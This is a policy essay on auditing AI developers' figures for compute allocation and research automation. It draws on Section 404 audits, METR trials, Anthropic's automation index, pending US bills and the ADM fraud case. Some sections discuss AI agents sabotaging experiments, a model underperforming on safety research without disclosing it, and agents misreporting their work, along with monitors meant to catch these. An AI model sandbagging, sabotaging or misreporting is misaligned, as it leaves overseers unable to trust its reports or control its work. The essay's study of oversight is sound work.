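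Other published figures are even harder to compare. The 42% that EconoTimes reports from a Sonar survey is an average of estimates by technology professionals, and covers code that AI generated or "significantly assisted". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a figure of 20% to 30% from Microsoft's chief executive in April 2025, but only for some projects. It also notes that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged changes a week with no human-written code, but without a total, this count can't be converted to a percentage.

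Controls over the labels are fairly simple. The coding tool should mark its own lines as it writes them, because people who label by hand will forget. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, a coding-tool company. The main gap arises when a researcher pastes a chatbot's code into a file and the system records it as human work. To catch this, the auditor could compare a sample of "human" changes with the chatbot's logs from the same day.

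If the auditor found that a chatbot wrote 6% of the lines labelled as human, the developer would have to relabel 60,000 lines as AI-written, which would raise AI's share from 80% to 80.6%. In this example, the choice of denominator affects AI's share far more than labelling errors do.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI can be a poor measure of automated research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than individual productivity. If AI writes more code and people spend longer checking it, AI's share of the code rises faster than its share of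 the work.

### Staff surveys and the METR trials

A company could still publish a wrong number even if it asked everyone the same questions, kept managers from seeing individual answers and let nobody change the results.

The clearest evidence comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. According to *IACDM* (2026), which proposes a method for AI-assisted programming, the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

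For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, that means the developers expected to take 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had taken 80, and actually took 119. If their employer had surveyed them afterwards and published a 20% time saving, the auditor would have had no reason to object to the controls, because the people who did the work had answered honestly about tasks they had just finished.

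The first trial's result applies to the tools of early 2025, and developers probably work faster with AI now. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 developers to do more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

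METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

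Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take five hours each by hand and 10% less time with AI, and two other tasks that take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI.

| Tasks in the experiment | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 40 | 36 | 10% |
| All ten tasks | 80 | 40 | 50% |

If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the experiment will show a saving of 10% even with perfect timekeeping. An auditor would call this a completeness problem, like the deliveries that nobody recorded at the restaurant chain. A company therefore can't necessarily fix a bad survey by running an experiment instead. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and is working on other designs, including giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

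Survey results also depend heavily on the wording. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more value they produced, the medians from three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week might report a huge gain in speed, even if the project hardly needed the dashboard.

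METR ran controls on its data. It gave each response points for contradictions, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, and removed 10 of the 359 responses for having too many points. This catches careless answers but not sincere mistakes. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

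Anthropic has publicly cited a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic risk report, cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. A Redwood Research author doubts the fourfold figure but considers better measurement "hard but doable".

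METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Both changes would probably make the answers more accurate, but an auditor would still have nothing to check them against. A controls opinion might do harm, because many readers would take the auditor's signature as support for the reported number. If a company wants assurance on a survey, the auditor's conclusion should cover only how the company ran it, and the company should publish the questions.

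### Researchers' time

If AI takes over research, researchers will probably spend less time writing code and more time instructing agents and checking their work. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking this with software that monitors each researcher's screen and sorts the activity into categories. Someone still has to build the software and address employees' privacy concerns.

An auditor could test a log like this fairly well, for example by picking 100 hours at random, soon after they happen, and asking each researcher what they were doing. If the software has recorded time spent checking an agent's code as ordinary coding, some answers will differ from the log. The company also needs a control for people who switch the software off, such as a weekly comparison of logged hours with staff calendars.

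Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and the software logs 30 of them, including nine spent checking AI output. The other ten go to meetings, conversations and thinking. Checking therefore takes up 30% of logged time but only 22.5% of the week. A developer could safely report the 30% as a share of screen time, and an auditor could support it, but neither could say much about the ten unlogged hours.

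Agents make even the logged hours ambiguous. Some developers in METR's follow-up had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. If a researcher writes a paper for an hour while three agents run experiments, the log might show an hour of writing and no research. Criteria could specify how to record that hour, but the log would then measure researchers' attention, and the agents' three hours of work would have to be counted from compute records.

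### Major decisions and incidents

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking AI involvement in major decisions with a short survey built into the approval process. Before a large training run, the person signing off would record whether AI proposed the options, drafted the memo or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged, and how crucial its role was.

The company could block a large run until someone fills in the form. If the scheduler's log shows 14 large runs in a quarter and the company has 12 forms, the auditor knows two are missing. The auditor can also search the AI system's logs to see whether the system drafted a memo.

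A regulator would most want to know how crucial AI was, which is a matter of opinion. A director who reads and approves an AI system's plan may honestly say that the AI's role was minor, reasoning that any competent person would have chosen the same plan. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A developer could avoid part of the problem by reporting only facts, such as the share of decision memos that AI drafted, and an auditor could give an opinion on the controls over that reporting.

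Records of incidents, in which AI tries to subvert real research work, have the opposite problem. Each entry in the log may be accurate, but the total includes only what the monitors caught. Suppose AI systems make 200 attempts in one year and the monitors catch 20%, so the company reports 40. If there are only 100 attempts the next year but better monitors catch 80%, the company reports 80, twice as many as before, even though attempts fell by half.

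Staff also have to decide whether an agent sabotaged an experiment or just misunderstood its instructions. A company that wants to report few cases of sabotage can easily classify them as misunderstandings, so someone outside the research team should make that decision.

An audit opinion on incident monitoring would be more useful than one on the incident count. The auditor could watch staff instruct a model to sabotage 50 test experiments and see how many attempts the monitors catch. If they catch 45, the detection rate for staged attempts is 90%. The rate may be lower for real attempts, since a model that sabotages research on its own might behave differently from one following instructions.

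Anthropic has published figures on how it monitors its agents, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of the highest-priority transcripts go to human reviewers.

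An auditor might therefore read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that no person saw. If the auditor read 300 and found no subversion, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those transcripts contained any. But at 100,000 such transcripts a week, as many as 1,000 could contain subversion. Lowering that limit to 100 would take a sample of about 3,000, which would still leave out the transcripts that the system didn't flag.

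### Segregation of duties

Accountants use segregation of duties to try to prevent any one person from both causing an error and hiding it. Different people approve a transaction, carry it out, record it and check the record. A restaurant manager who orders the chicken, records the delivery and approves the invoice can invent deliveries alone, but if three people split those jobs, at least two have to cooperate.

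At an AI developer, the same principle means that the head of a research team shouldn't decide how to classify the team's own work when the company is close to a regulatory threshold.

AI agents make this harder because a single agent might design an experiment, run it, label its purpose, summarise the results and write the log entry that records a human review. A company that measures automation from such entries is relying on the agent's own account of its work.

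Detailed logs of an AI agent's work are fairly good evidence when the surrounding software writes them, recording each command, the time it ran and the files it changed. The agent's own explanations are weaker evidence, because models can give misleading reasons for what they did. The most important control is therefore to keep the basic record in a system that logs agents' actions automatically and that agents can't edit. An auditor could then compare that record with the agent's summary and require an explanation for any discrepancy, such as a summary that mentions 12 experiments when the scheduler shows 31 jobs.

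Even a complete log of actions can mislead. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A log of that work could be accurate and still not show that the model could have done better.

Companies also use AI to do the checking. A snapshot Anthropic published in September 2026 includes an index of the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline figure, which depends on Claude at two stages. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the results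 on Epoch AI's proposed scale of automation levels.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at the "collaboration" level or higher. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

Having a separate Claude do the rating is better than letting one instance do everything, but it isn't as good as having two people, who usually make different mistakes. If the investigator misjudges 10% of tasks and the rater misses 10% of errors, whoever makes them, 1% of tasks end up with an uncaught error. If the rater shares the investigator's blind spots and misses 60% of its errors, that rises to 6%.

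An auditor could check which is closer to the truth by having people rate a random 200 of the tasks. If Claude rated 52 of these at the "leads" level and people agreed on only 32, the share would fall from 26% to 16%. The auditor could also have another company's model rate the tasks, or test the rater on cases with known answers.

Anthropic did something like the last of these in another study. It asked a Claude judge whether a model or a human researcher had suggested the better next step at 129 moments where the human had gone off course, and the judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 64% of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured Claude would have scored the models much higher on the second set, so this is good evidence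 against a crude bias, although it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The index also depends on how the company weights tasks. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories. Those might take up 10% of researchers' hours or 50%, so weighting by time could give a very different figure. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for rating errors or weights to explain, provided the method stayed the same. But a regulator with a threshold at 25% would need to know the exact weights.

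Outsiders with good access to a company's evidence may still struggle to interpret it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence. Readers of an audit opinion also have to trust the auditor's judgement, but the auditor measures the company against public criteria.

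## Audits of AI developers in current bills and proposals

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used financial auditing as one model for checking AI in its March 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The report recommended that the government require independent audits of high-risk AI systems and help develop guidance for auditors. Financial auditors could already judge a company against settled accounting rules, but no similar rules existed for AI.

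Lawmakers have since included outside audits in several bills and laws. Most would have the auditor assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risk as it promised, and none would require an opinion on a figure for compute or automation.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger developers would need a yearly audit, and the largest would also need repeated assessments by a government-licensed "independent verification organization".

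| | Section 404(b) | FRONTIER Act annual audit | FRONTIER Act licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Larger public companies | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Question for the auditor | Are the controls effective? | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Do the developer's measures keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
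| Criteria | Usually COSO | The framework that the developer wrote | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who oversees the auditor | PCAOB | Nobody in particular | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What the public sees | The opinion and any material weakness | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

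Suppose a developer's framework promises that a safety team will review every new model before staff use it internally. The developer introduces five models in a year, and the team reviews the last one three weeks late. Under the bill, the auditor would decide whether the developer had "substantially complied", describe the late review if it was a material deviation, and assess the internal controls in detail, but wouldn't have to conclude whether those controls are effective. The bill also doesn't define a material deviation, while AS 2201 carefully defines a material weakness.

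Under Section 404, a company chooses its own controls, but outsiders wrote the COSO principles used to judge them. An AI developer would write its own criteria under the FRONTIER Act. If its framework committed it to reviewing models only "where appropriate", a late review might not violate the framework. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which could reduce this problem.

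The bill's penalties give developers more reason to write vague promises into their frameworks. A developer must comply with its own framework, so finishing a review three weeks late could be a violation. At up to $1 million a day, the fine could reach $21 million. Section 404 attaches no fine to a material weakness, so a public company has less to lose by admitting one. Unlike Sections 302 and 906, the bill doesn't require executives to certify anything personally.

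The FRONTIER Act's independence rules for the annual audit are shorter than those for financial auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Sarbanes-Oxley also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit rules have no such ban, so a firm could probably help write a developer's framework one year and audit compliance with it the next.

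The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, as much as a financial auditor could ask for. But the developer could restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read the records on its premises. Financial auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, partly so that PCAOB inspectors can check their work. An AI auditor who couldn't take notes would have few working papers for an inspector to check.

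The licensed assessment requires a much harder judgement, because weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk requires forecasting both. The assessor would have to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness", a phrase that uses financial auditing terms without their definitions.

The assessor would have a strong reason to report problems, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. Lawsuits would pose little risk to it. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and an assessor that followed the rules couldn't be guilty of that. Investors can sue financial auditors more easily.

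### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

Under the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, twice a year one licensed organisation would check the compliance of every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million and judge whether the developer's risk management was adequate. It would report to the government on the developer's internal controls and any material weakness in compliance.

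The draft resembles Section 404 more closely than the FRONTIER Act does in two ways: one firm does both jobs, as in an integrated audit, and every auditor answers to a regulator. But its transparency rules and the centre that licenses the auditors would both expire three years after enactment. Companies' Section 404 costs did not settle until about the third year, so developers could pay the high early costs and then see the system lapse.

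### Who would license the auditors

The draft gives licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department centre whose staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to establish that centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead give licensing to the new Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

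Either official would be closer to the sitting administration than the PCAOB. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that collects its own fees, although the SEC appoints its board and approves its standards. A licensor inside the Commerce Department could come under pressure to treat developers more leniently or harshly depending on whether the administration favoured them.

The PCAOB also writes one auditing standard for every firm. Under both federal proposals, each applicant for a licence would instead propose its own tests and methods, and the government would approve them subject to minimum requirements. This flexibility could help while nobody knows which tests work best, but two organisations could reach different conclusions about the same developer just because they used different tests.

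The organisations that assess developers would also have few clients. An organisation with two very large developers as clients could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. The FRONTIER Act takes some account of this problem, since it would require the GAO to report every year on the market for these organisations and on threats to their independence.

### Where the federal proposals stand

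Neither proposal had become law by December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a September committee vote on the bill and hoped to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

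Supporters of any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but that the form of any new legislation is still unclear.

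On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Participating companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

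That resembles the arrangement at a public company, which has internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But a company in a voluntary scheme can narrow its audit or stop it after a bad year.

### State laws

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

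Under current SEC rules, the first auditor's opinion on Anthropic's financial controls would be as of 31 December 2027, one day before the Illinois audit requirement begins. If the SEC's exemption takes effect before then, Anthropic would need an outside audit of its compliance with Illinois law years before it needed one of its financial controls.

California has set rules for AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate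 Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Among these measures, this definition is the closest to the subject of an auditor's opinion on internal controls. But according to a BSA letter on SB 813, amendments in August made clear that developers don't have to undergo such an audit to operate. A developer could therefore choose an audit only when it expected a good result, which Section 404 prevents for the companies it covers.

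Another California law that Newsom signed in September requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside child-safety audits, according to Lau and colleagues. Those audits cover the product that customers use, so the auditors wouldn't examine a developer's research records.

### Research proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes that auditors with access to confidential information check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and judge its practices against relevant standards. In accounting, checking a company's own claims is called attestation.

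Brundage and colleagues introduce four AI Assurance Levels to show how rigorous an audit was. At level 1, the auditor spends a limited time on particular systems. At level 4, the auditor checks the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

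Insiders who collude can deceive a Section 404 auditor even when the audit provides reasonable assurance. The top assurance level is supposed to prevent this. That would be valuable for compute records, where an executive could relabel jobs to stay under a regulatory threshold. It would also be much more intrusive than an annual audit, and the level recommended for the near term stops well short of it.

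Gomez and colleagues (December 2025) start inside the company, with an internal audit function that would test a developer's own controls over catastrophic risk and give its board independent assurance. They compare options for:

- what the auditors cover, from individual models to company governance
- whether they are employees, outsiders or a mixture
- how often they audit
- how much sensitive information they see

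Nobody would have to sign a public opinion, so this is closer to Section 404(a) than to 404(b).

Internal audit could still make an outside audit easier, as at the restaurant chain. An AI developer's internal auditors could re-check a sample of job labels every month, and an outside auditor could then retest part of that sample. The developer would probably also show its own staff details of unreleased research that it wouldn't show an accounting firm. But internal auditors work for the company they check, and this weakness matters most when management has a reason to cheat.

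### Whether any of these would cover compute or automation

An auditor could come across compute or automation records under any of these schemes, but would not have to test them.

| Measure | What the auditor attests | What could bring in compute or automation records |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | Compliance with the developer's framework | A promise in the framework to measure them |
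| FRONTIER Act licensed assessment | Adequacy of risk management | An assessor who asks for them as evidence |
| Great American AI Act draft | Compliance and adequacy | A promise in the framework, or a request from the assessor |
| Illinois law | Compliance | A promise in the developer's framework |
| California laws | Controls needed to comply with state law | A state law that requires the figures |
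| AI Assurance Levels | Safety and security claims, and practices judged against standards | A safety claim that depends on them |
| Internal audit (Gomez and colleagues) | Controls, to the board | A decision by the board |

A promise in a developer's framework is the most realistic of these today. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once AI does a certain share of its research. An auditor checking compliance would have to ask how the company measures that share and who decides when it has reached the threshold. But the developer could delete the promise. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have 30 days to publish a justification, and the next audit would use the new framework.

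The FRONTIER Act also provides a way to require compute allocation figures without another act of Congress. After each licensed assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes any additional information required by regulation. The Under Secretary could probably use this provision to ask for a quarter's compute allocation, and a material misstatement in the report could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the assessor's signed opinion in the report covers only whether the developer's fixes are adequate, so the compute figures would be unaudited.

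The bill already depends on one such figure, a developer's spending on AI development. A developer counts as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months, and the definition of that spending doesn't mention serving customers. Ignoring other costs, a developer that spent $16.5 billion on compute and recorded 40% of it as serving customers would have development spending of $9.9 billion, just below the threshold. If 2.5% of all its compute was internal research logged under customer keys, as in the earlier example, the true amount would be about $10.3 billion, and the developer would need a licensed assessor.

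The bill does not require an auditor to check how much a developer spends. The disclosure statement that developers must file covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not spending. Developers near the spending threshold are the ones with a reason to misstate the figure. A company such as Anthropic, which spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026, is probably far above the threshold.

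New York's new AI office may consider further reporting requirements, which might include automation figures, but the FRONTIER Act could prevent this if passed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, and it is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If courts treated automation figures as a form of catastrophic-risk transparency, New York couldn't require developers to report them. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement too, and developers would be subject to the federal one instead.

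## Is the recording process easier to audit than the figure?

A government that wanted an auditor's opinion on compute or automation records would have to decide whether the opinion should cover the controls, the figures or both. Alternatively, a developer's executives could sign a statement about their own controls, as exempt public companies do under Section 404(a), and hire no auditor.

Section 404 offers no example of a standalone opinion on controls, because the PCAOB requires auditors to audit controls and financial statements together. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board likewise wrote its standard only for auditors who do both. The nearest precedent for a standalone opinion is a SOC report.

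### Four designs compared

| | Management's signed statement | Controls opinion alone | Figures opinion alone | Both opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The developer's definitions | Definitions, plus a framework such as COSO | Definitions precise enough to sort any job | Precise definitions and a framework |
| Confidential data the auditor sees | None | Access settings, records of changes, some jobs | The full job log, cloud invoices, more jobs | All of it |
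| Skills | The developer's own | Testing of software controls, some AI engineering | AI engineering, sampling | All of these |
| Systems that change every few months | Management can update its statement at once | The auditor has to test again after each big change | Each figure covers a finished period | New tests each period |
| Cost | Lowest | Mostly fixed | Recurs with every figure | Highest, but less than two separate audits |
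| False comfort | Readers may think that somebody checked | Readers may think that the number is right | Readers may trust the next number too | Readers may think that nobody could have cheated |

An audit of controls would show the auditor more confidential information than a developer might hope. To test whether staff label jobs correctly, the auditor has to repeat the label review on a sample of jobs, which means reading the code those jobs ran. In their plan for auditing AI developers, Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the private information that auditors should see. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise it.

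Testing controls also wouldn't save much direct checking. In the earlier compute example, an auditor with no evidence about controls had to trace 134 hours to the people behind them. If the auditor could set control risk at 20%, the number would fall to 62. Tracing each one takes three hours of an engineer's time, so the auditor would save about 216 engineer hours, and testing the controls might well take longer. The restaurant chain's auditor saves more because a material error there is 0.6% of food costs, compared with about 2% of the hours under test in the compute example, and finding smaller errors takes bigger samples.

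The better reason to test controls over compute is that tracing 134 hours, or even 1,340, proves little if an engineer can edit the job log without leaving a record.

Cost shouldn't decide the matter for companies of this size, and finding skilled people is harder than finding the money. Few accountants or AI engineers have the skills both to test a control and to tell an experiment from a training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms without the full range of expertise subcontract or form consortia.

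### The case for starting with controls

Some automation figures, such as the share of research that AI "leads", have no true value that anyone could compute. An auditor could give an opinion on the figure itself only against criteria that define it completely. But an auditor could establish that the developer used the same method every quarter, which would make the trend informative even if the level is wrong.

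Suppose a developer's rating method consistently overstates AI's share by 25%. If the true share rises from 16% to 24% between two quarters, the developer reports a rise from 20% to 30%. Both shares grow by half, so the error doesn't affect the reported growth rate. But if the developer switched to a more generous rating model between the quarters, some or all of the reported rise could come from the switch. Anthropic's index faces this problem whenever the company replaces the Claude models that produce it. A useful control would require the new model to rate a sample of the old tasks before the company publishes a comparison.

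Starting with controls also preserves evidence. Governments and auditors may take years to agree on criteria for compute allocation. If they agree in 2029, a developer could recalculate its 2027 shares from old job records. But an auditor hired in 2029 would struggle to verify that those records were complete, because the developer may have replaced the chips and the staff may have left. An auditor working in 2027 could have checked the records against the machines.

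A developer can also publish a controls opinion without publishing any figures, so competitors learn nothing about its research strategy. This advantage is limited, because an auditor could instead confirm a less revealing statement about the figures, such as that internal use stayed below 12% of compute, without disclosing the exact share. The full figure could go to a regulator in confidence. A controls opinion is still easier to publish for a developer that won't reveal even whether its share is below a threshold.

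Together these arguments make a good case for controls as a first step. They don't show that a controls opinion is enough.

### Controls over an undefined number

In its 2023 opinion on the controls of Archer-Daniels-Midland, a US food and commodities company, Ernst & Young defines internal control over financial reporting partly by reference to generally accepted accounting principles. The opinion appears in the company's annual report for 2022. All Section 404 opinions depend on those principles in the same way. Controls are effective if they produce accounts that follow the principles, so without such rules it isn't clear what the controls should achieve.

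Suppose a developer defines internal use as requests that staff type themselves, which leaves out agents running overnight. Its software labels every request correctly under that definition, and nobody edits the log. The developer reports that internal use takes 3% of its compute, and the auditor has no reason to withhold a clean opinion on the controls, although the share might be 12.5% under a broader definition.

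The simplest remedy is for the developer to publish its definitions with the audit opinion. Critics could then see that the 3% excludes agents, and a regulator could ask for the other number. The PCAOB already requires auditors to judge controls against a "suitable, recognized" framework, and a law could require suitable definitions as well. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to set the metrics and criteria themselves rather than accept the company's.

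Published definitions would let a reader follow one developer's figures over time, but comparing two developers' figures would require common criteria. If a developer keeps its definitions secret, the objection seems decisive, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from the auditor's opinion.

### Management override at ADM

The ADM case shows how senior staff can get around controls that look sound. Between 2020 and 2022, ADM repeatedly told investors that Nutrition, the smallest of its three business segments, would increase its profit by 15% to 20% a year. It also told them that the segments traded with one another at roughly market prices.

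According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), executives used rebates and price changes to move profit from the other two segments into Nutrition when Nutrition was in danger of missing its forecasts. No contract required these rebates and price changes, and outside customers couldn't get them. The amounts were $4.7 million for 2019, $20.7 million for 2021 and $9.1 million for 2022. Without the 2021 rebate, Nutrition's profit would have grown by 17% that year instead of the 20% ADM reported, which was exactly its target.

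The SEC calls this accounting and disclosure fraud. ADM and the two executives named in the order settled without admitting or denying the findings, and ADM paid a $40 million penalty, according to NYU SEED's *Archer-Daniels-Midland Company*.

ADM said in March 2024 that correcting its segment figures didn't change its consolidated statement of earnings. An AI developer that records compute for internal use as compute for experiments makes the same kind of error, because it misstates the split without changing the total.

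Ernst & Young had audited ADM since 1930, and in February 2023 it gave clean opinions on both the company's controls and its accounts for 2022. It singled out the valuation of commodities, including about $9 billion of inventory, as especially difficult to audit. A year later, it concluded that ADM's controls had not been effective at the end of 2023, as CPA Practice Advisor's *ADM Seeks to Reassure Investors Amid Accounting Probe* (2024) reported. ADM blamed inadequate controls over sales between segments. Those controls had presumably been weak a year earlier too, since staff recorded the last of the adjustments in December 2022.

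The SEC (2026) also sued Vikram Luthar, who became ADM's chief financial officer in April 2022. Its complaint alleges that ADM's controller rejected retroactive transfers to Nutrition in September 2022 because no contract required them. It also alleges that Luthar continued to pressure the controller, who approved a $2.5 million rebate about a month before the end of the year. If so, an auditor who tested whether the controller approved such adjustments would have found the approval, even though the controller gave it under pressure.

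Luthar also signed management's report that the controls were effective. If ADM had needed only a signed statement, investors would have had nothing else to rely on. The signature did give the SEC grounds to act, and the SEC's complaint includes a charge over Luthar's certification of the annual report. But ADM began its internal investigation only after learning in June 2023 that the SEC was investigating. When ADM announced its investigation in January 2024, its shares fell 24% on the next trading day.

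This case counts against all four designs. The controls opinion and the figures opinion were both clean, so override is no reason to prefer one over the other. The best defense of auditing is that Ernst & Young was auditing a whole company, in which prices between segments were a small matter, while an auditor hired to check compute allocation would focus mainly on the split.

### Catching an override in compute records

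An executive may need to move only small amounts. In the compute example, internal use actually took 12.5% of the logged hours, just over the regulator's 12% threshold. Relabelling 1.1 million hours as experiments would bring the reported share to just under 12%. An auditor who picked 134 hours at random from the other categories would have about a 43% chance of finding none of the relabelled hours. If one did turn up, it would look like an ordinary mistake.

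As long as executives can't edit the record of changes, reviewing late label changes would be far more effective than random sampling, because the 1.1 million hours would stand out. The PCAOB already expects something close to this. Its examples of controls against override include controls over late or unusual entries, end-of-period adjustments, and pressures on managers to falsify results.

Pressure was a major factor at ADM. Bonuses for executives in all three segments depended partly on Nutrition's growth, so those who gave up profit to Nutrition could gain by agreeing. Some still complained, and one told Nutrition's president that "the charitable bank is closed". At an AI developer, nobody loses anything when hours move from internal use to experiments, so people may resist even less. A developer could at least avoid tying anyone's pay to the reported share, and send late label changes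 to a board committee.

An executive who orders research teams to mislabel jobs can avoid leaving a trail by giving the order early. If the teams label agents' work as experiments from the first day of the quarter, the record will show no changes. Only an auditor who reads a sample of the jobs and compares them with the definition of an experiment would notice. The risk of executive override is therefore a strong reason to have auditors give separate opinions on the recording process and the figure.

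### Opinions that go out of date

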